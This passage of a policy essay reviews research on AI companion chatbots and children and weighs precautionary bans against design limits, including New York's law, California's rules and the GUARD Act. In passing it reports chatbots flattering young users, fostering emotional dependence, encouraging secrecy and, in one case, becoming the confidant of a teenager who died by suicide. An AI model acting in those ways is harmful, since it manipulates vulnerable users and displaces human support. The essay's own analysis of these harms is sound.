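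They also write that the negative associations are concentrated among users with small offline networks. In the revised version of the paper, people with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, perhaps because they were lonely, but the researchers found no evidence that this use was worse for them than for others.

The best cross-sectional data on minors has the same problem. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey counted every kind of AI, including homework tools and search summaries. Common Sense Media leaves open whether lonely children turn to AI or whether heavy use crowds out healthier ways of coping.

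There is little longitudinal evidence, and the main study included no minors. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the end had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced that time or whether people who already had less of it turned to the chatbot. They also lost 63% of the original sample, mostly because participants had left the website used to recruit them.

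Three experiments are relevant to children's use of AI companions, but all were done with adults. Critics of chatbots most often cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), which is also the easiest of the three to misread. In it, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot.

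That last finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. McLean correctly describes the result as an association but calls it "effects" in her next sentence.

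The randomized comparisons were inconclusive. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average, far less than the two hours Character.ai has claimed for its users.

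A smaller trial did have a comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, and people who chat with Replika because a researcher asked them to may never become attached to it.

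The closest match to the social media reduction experiments appeared in November 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment, but their mood and broader well-being did not measurably improve. The effect on loneliness is smaller than the 0.19 to 0.28 that Haidt and Rausch report for depression and anxiety when people cut back on social media. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison.

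There are almost no natural experiments, the last of the seven lines of evidence. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies quasi-experimental methods to companion users on social media, but these people chose to take up a companion, whereas students did not choose when Facebook reached their college. Character.ai may have created a better natural experiment in November 2025, when it began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, a change noted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). Researchers could compare teenagers who lost their companions with similar teenagers who used other apps.

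### Do chatbots replace friends?

Haidt and Rausch are confident that chatbots will replace children's relationships rather than augment them. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, made much the same claim in the press release for its survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), describing a generation that is replacing human connection. The survey gives little support for this. Among teenagers who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with friends than with the bot, 13% spent about equal time, and 6% spent more time with the bot.

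These figures show that AI companions have not entirely replaced friends for most teenagers, but they are a poor measure of whether companions reduce time with friends. A girl who spends ten hours a week with friends and two with a chatbot is in the 80%, even if she used to spend twelve with friends. Robb and Mann also found that 33% of users had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a real person. Among the adult Replika users that McLean discusses, 8% said the bot had displaced in-person relationships, compared with 13% of those in crisis.

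The deactivation experiment is the best evidence that displacement happens, because the researchers decided who gave up AI. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. But 84% of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI can displace human contact even when people aren't looking for a friend. This complicates Haidt and Rausch's case, because they tell parents to refuse companions and toys, while the strongest evidence for their mechanism comes from everyday assistants, which their advice doesn't cover.

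There is also some evidence that companions can augment relationships. In the 2025 survey, 39% of teenage users said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often to start conversations. These teenagers may be wrong about where they learned the skills. But Haidt and Rausch cite teenagers' self-reports as evidence against social media, so they can't dismiss this finding only because it is self-reported.

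Which children become attached to AI companions may matter more than the average effect across all children. In *I am here for you* (2025), the adolescents most drawn to chatbots with a warmer, more personal style were those with poorer family and peer relationships and more stress and anxiety. Such children have fewer friendships for a chatbot to displace and may benefit most from one that helps them practise social skills, but they may also be harmed most if it makes avoiding people comfortable.

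Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, gives the best reason to worry about children using AI companions. Teenagers learn to get along with others partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and a chatbot that always agrees provides none of these. A companion could plausibly harm teenagers this way, and a trial on adults would miss it. But the studies so far can't test this theory, because they are too short and too few of them follow adolescents. Haidt and Rausch have good reason to suspect that chatbots will replace some of the time children spend with people, but not enough evidence to be confident that this will generally happen, or that chatbots won't also help some children make friends.

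## How to weigh the cost of delay against the cost of restriction

Researchers don't yet know whether AI companions harm most of the children who use them, so the practical dispute is about what to do in the meantime. Haidt and Rausch's precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the makers, and children go without the product until the makers meet it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. Its article *Policymakers Should Further Study the Benefits and Risks of AI Companions* appeared in November 2024, a month after Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.ai. ITIF argued that because the effects were under-researched, "premature regulation would be unwise", and Congress should first pay for studies, particularly of children. Companies would keep selling AI companions while other people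 studied whether they cause harm.

ITIF didn't say how much data would justify regulation, and Haidt and Rausch don't say what would prove safety. So a determined supporter of either rule could keep its default in place for as long as the research stayed inconclusive.

Both rules also combine two decisions that legislators can make separately: who must produce the evidence, and whether children may use the product until it arrives. California separated them in September 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that developers in California will have to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit, but won't have to withdraw the chatbot first. A parent who follows Haidt and Rausch's advice keeps the child from using the product without requiring the company to prove anything.

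ITIF has since changed its position. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in 2026, it says recent tragedies "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". It still opposes bans, universal age checks and time limits, but it praises a Utah law that requires makers of mental-health chatbots to test that their products pose no greater risk than a human therapist. The law puts the burden of proof on the maker, so part of the remaining disagreement is whether makers of chatbots that act as friends should carry the same burden as makers of chatbots that act as therapists.

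### The window of opportunity

Waiting for better evidence would be less risky if legislators could act as easily in five years as they can now. Haidt and Rausch think acting will be harder once AI companions are entrenched, and Bernstein explains why in the essay that Rausch introduced. When a technology is new, she writes, there is a brief window in which outsiders can influence its design, business model and use. Academics spent years urging developers to build privacy into their products, but by the time the public and policymakers heard them, people were used to having little privacy online, and companies such as Meta had large business interests to defend. In August 2025 she thought the window for AI companions was still open, because their business models were still changing and children were less invested in them than in social media or games.

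Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, adds that users' attachments make change harder. Adults in intimate relationships with chatbots were greatly distressed when a new version altered the bot's personality. A legislature that waits to act until many teenagers have such relationships will itself cause some of that distress. She also writes that delay "is not a neutral choice", because in every month without action, all users serve as the test population.

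Recent events support part of this account. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. But entrenchment seems to delay regulation more than it prevents it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California has just required social media companies either to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off. This comes very late, but it suggests that failing to regulate early leads to years of extra harm rather than a permanent loss of control.

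Bernstein admits that early regulation carries "the risk of restricting still unknown future benefits". She accepts that risk because she thinks society usually errs in the other direction, and she notes that Congress nearly adopted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. She also says age limits can be temporary if the balance of harms and benefits changes. This matters because a mistaken limit does far less harm if it lasts three years than if it lasts thirty. But such laws can also become entrenched. A legislator who votes to restore children's access to companions will probably be blamed for the next suicide, while few voters will notice the support that lonely teenagers missed under the ban.

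### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these delays affect the decision. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a calculation by Rausch.

Let p be the probability that AI companions do children more harm than good. If they do, each year without restrictions costs H. If they don't, each year of restriction costs B in lost benefits. Restriction is then the better bet when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

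which is the same as p > B / (H + B). If the yearly harm would be four times the yearly benefit, so that H = 4B, the threshold is one in five, or 20%. Legislators who thought the product was probably safe could still be right to restrict it.

Now suppose that researchers need five years to settle the question, and that legislators could impose or lift limits as soon as they did. Waiting would risk five years of harm, and restriction would risk five years of lost benefits. Because the two periods are equally long, the threshold stays at 20%, and a long study is not by itself a reason to act early.

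Entrenchment can lower the threshold for restriction. If late limits take another five years to work, waiting risks ten years of harm while restriction still risks only five years of lost benefits, so the threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. But if a mistaken ban also lasts five years too long, the threshold returns to 20%.

| Assumptions | Cost of waiting if the product is harmful | Cost of restricting if it is safe | Restrict if p is above |
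|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4B, limits easy to impose or lift after five years | 20B | 5B | 20% |
| H = 4B, late limits take five more years to work | 40B | 5B | 11% |
| H = 4B, late limits and mistaken bans both last five more years | 40B | 10B | 20% |
| H = 4B, late limits take five more years, mistaken ban lasts 20 years in all | 40B | 20B | 33% |
| H = B, late limits take five more years to work | 10B | 5B | 33% |

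Haidt and Rausch explain why limits are hard to impose once AI companions are entrenched. This strengthens the case for acting early only if a mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken delay, and they don't explain how an unnecessary ban would end.

H and B also differ between children. A toddler can get most of the benefits of a talking teddy bear from an ordinary one, so B is small. If H were 20 times B, the threshold would be below 5% even without entrenchment. For a sixteen-year-old with nobody to confide in, B might be as large as H, and the threshold would be 50%. The November 2025 essay gives the same advice for both children.

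### From parental refusal to age bans

Parental refusal, which Haidt and Rausch recommend, is the easiest measure to reverse. A parent who later decides that a companion is harmless can install it, and other users don't have to prove their age in the meantime. A strict precautionary rule is therefore much easier to defend for a family than for a legislature. But refusal protects only children whose parents know what to refuse. Bernstein takes five approaches from social media law: parental tools, a duty of care or loyalty, restrictions on addictive features, compulsory risk assessment, and a minimum age. She wants parental tools combined with direct limits on companies, partly because children can use chatbots in private.

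A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, and a duty of loyalty requires them to act in children's interests. Bernstein cites a North Carolina bill that would use a duty of loyalty to stop chatbots from creating emotional dependence. Such duties can cover tricks not yet invented, but ITIF objects that "harm" is vague. A company afraid of lawsuits might block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders along with dangerous ones.

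Design limits are more specific. On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen companion chatbot features for users under 18. According to Levy, the bot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child, and it may not use flattery, send sexually explicit material, or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. California's new chatbot law, which OpenAI supported, sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher.

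New York's law targets both dangerous content and the pretence of friendship that worries Haidt and Rausch, but it will be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. ITIF similarly argues that sycophancy is hard to define, because one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them fawning. It also cites a study in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. That preference is a weak argument for allowing chatbots to flatter thirteen-year-olds, because the concern is that they will like it too much.

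Adding design limits to the worked example weakens the case for a ban. If the limits removed half the harm of a bad product and a tenth of the benefit of a good one, then with H = 4B and no entrenchment, they would be worth imposing once p exceeded about 5%. A ban on top of them could prevent only the remaining harm, so its threshold would rise from 20% to about 31%. People who think companions are quite likely safe could therefore support New York's law and oppose a ban.

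Bernstein wants regulators to treat AI companions more like drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. An agency could also recall a bot already on the market, making the company withdraw it until it had been redesigned. She expects most recalls to be voluntary, as they are for cars, because companies know that the regulator can act if they don't. A common standard would also help a company that wants to make a less addictive bot but fears losing users to its rivals.

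Bernstein argues that the proposals people call bans are really recalls, since they leave customer service bots alone and let companies return with safer products. She notes that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter about deficiencies, and that most applicants who resubmit eventually win approval. Allowing resubmission is an attractive way to keep a mistaken restriction from becoming permanent, but a simple age ban has no procedure for it. A company can redesign its bot until it is no longer a companion, but it can't apply for approval by showing that a companion is safe for fifteen-year-olds. Bernstein acknowledges that no agency yet has the authority to recall these products.

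### The GUARD Act

The leading proposed federal ban is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. In *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), his office says the bill would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is not human. The bill would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves.

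The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May. It was still there in August (Hinduja, 2026, *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*), and as of early December 2026 there was no sign that the full Senate had voted on it. Congress also has other bills to reconcile. In June, the House passed its online safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

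Rausch's introduction to Bernstein's essay predates the GUARD Act, and his November essay with Haidt doesn't mention it, so neither text is an endorsement.

Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist at Florida Atlantic University who co-wrote the university's survey of teenage chatbot users, supports parts of the bill but objects to how it defines the chatbots it covers. The amended text applies to chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meet one of two further tests. A bot meets the first if it persistently expresses affection or engages with a user's emotional disclosures. It meets the second if it has a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

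Hinduja says that a homework assistant could count as a companion if a teenager types that she had a bad day. That worry is reasonable because a sympathetic reply might count as emotional interaction. He also says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would meet the other test just by having a name and a consistent character. That is less convincing, because the chatbots would also have to present themselves as sentient, fictional or social beings. Still, companies may not want to argue this in court. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that fines could reach $100,000 per violation, and that civil libertarians expect companies to block minors from basic AI tools.

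ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* adds that the bill gives parents no way to consent and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. Bernstein opposes relying on parental consent because children routinely get around it and companies have little reason to enforce it. That objection doesn't address the bill's treatment of age, and a law could permit more at 16 than at 13 without involving parents.

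### Objections to keeping children out

Hinduja also disputes the use of social media as a precedent. He writes that child safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to a child, because the danger online was another person, and a chatbot has nobody on the other end. His example is Denver's public schools, which blocked ChatGPT partly for fear that a new group-chat feature would lead to cyberbullying. Rules against bullying do transfer badly to a homework assistant, but Haidt and Rausch compare the business models and the loss of time with people, and their argument doesn't depend on treating chatbots like strangers. Hinduja makes an exception for companion and role-play apps, which he thinks need the strongest safeguards.

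Hinduja is more persuasive about how hard it is to separate companion apps from other chatbots. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, reportedly began by asking ChatGPT for help with homework and over several months came to confide in it. Hinduja concludes that barring minors from companions would not have addressed this danger, because any assistant can become a confidant in the same way. This is in tension with his complaint that the GUARD Act would cover ChatGPT, since that coverage would have kept Raine off it. But he is right that safety tests should include long conversations. It also follows from Raine's case that a parent can refuse every product sold as a companion and still overlook a general assistant that a child comes to confide in.

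Another objection is that a ban would take support away from isolated teenagers. ITIF stresses that chatbots are available at any hour, and that some young people use them to discuss sexuality or illness when they feel unsafe doing so at home. Bernstein replies that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to bots and the least likely to seek the real contact they need. This identifies who is at risk, but it doesn't show that a particular lonely teenager would be better off without the bot. A better reply is that a chatbot that doesn't claim to love teenagers can still give them a frank answer or the number of a crisis line. Laws that restrict only the pretence of a relationship would still allow this, but the GUARD Act might prohibit it if its words about emotional disclosures are read broadly.

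Age limits also require adults to show that they aren't children. Hinduja says the GUARD Act would require an account and would not accept a stated birthdate as proof. According to The Record, users would have to verify their age repeatedly, with identity documents, biometrics or financial data. Every database of such documents is a target for thieves, so Hinduja wants phones to pass an age range to apps without revealing a name or birthdate, which Apple and Google have already made possible. ITIF prefers a voluntary flag that parents set on a child's device. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification, and to delete age data after verification. As New York's law shows, the problem also arises with rules gentler than a ban, because companies need to know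 who is a minor to apply those rules to minors alone.

Some teenagers will evade any check. Hinduja expects them to run models on their own devices or use foreign services with no safeguards. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove non-compliant apps from their American stores, and would pressure payment processors. These measures won't stop a seventeen-year-old who has downloaded a model, but they could keep AI companions away from many younger children.

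A deeper problem with the precautionary rule is that keeping children away from a product also prevents researchers from learning how it affects them. Bernstein proposes that companies test withdrawn products "on a limited basis" before reintroducing them, but she doesn't describe the test. A trial lasting several months, with a few hundred teenagers and their parents' consent, could check how a companion handles a crisis and whether it crowds out friends. It couldn't show that a child who grows up with a companion will have normal social skills at 25, so if that is the standard, no companion can meet it in advance.

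Drug regulators face a similar difficulty with rare and delayed side effects. They approve drugs on shorter trials and keep monitoring them afterwards. Bernstein wants such monitoring for AI companions too, partly because the models and the companies' business incentives change after launch. A usable precautionary rule would have to accept the same compromise, with short trials before release and the power to withdraw the product later.

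Differences between state laws could also help. From January 2027, researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in states without such limits, much as others compared colleges that received Facebook at different times. A uniform national ban would remove that comparison. If the ban also had no provision for trials, people would be unlikely to discover if it was a mistake, and B would keep accumulating.
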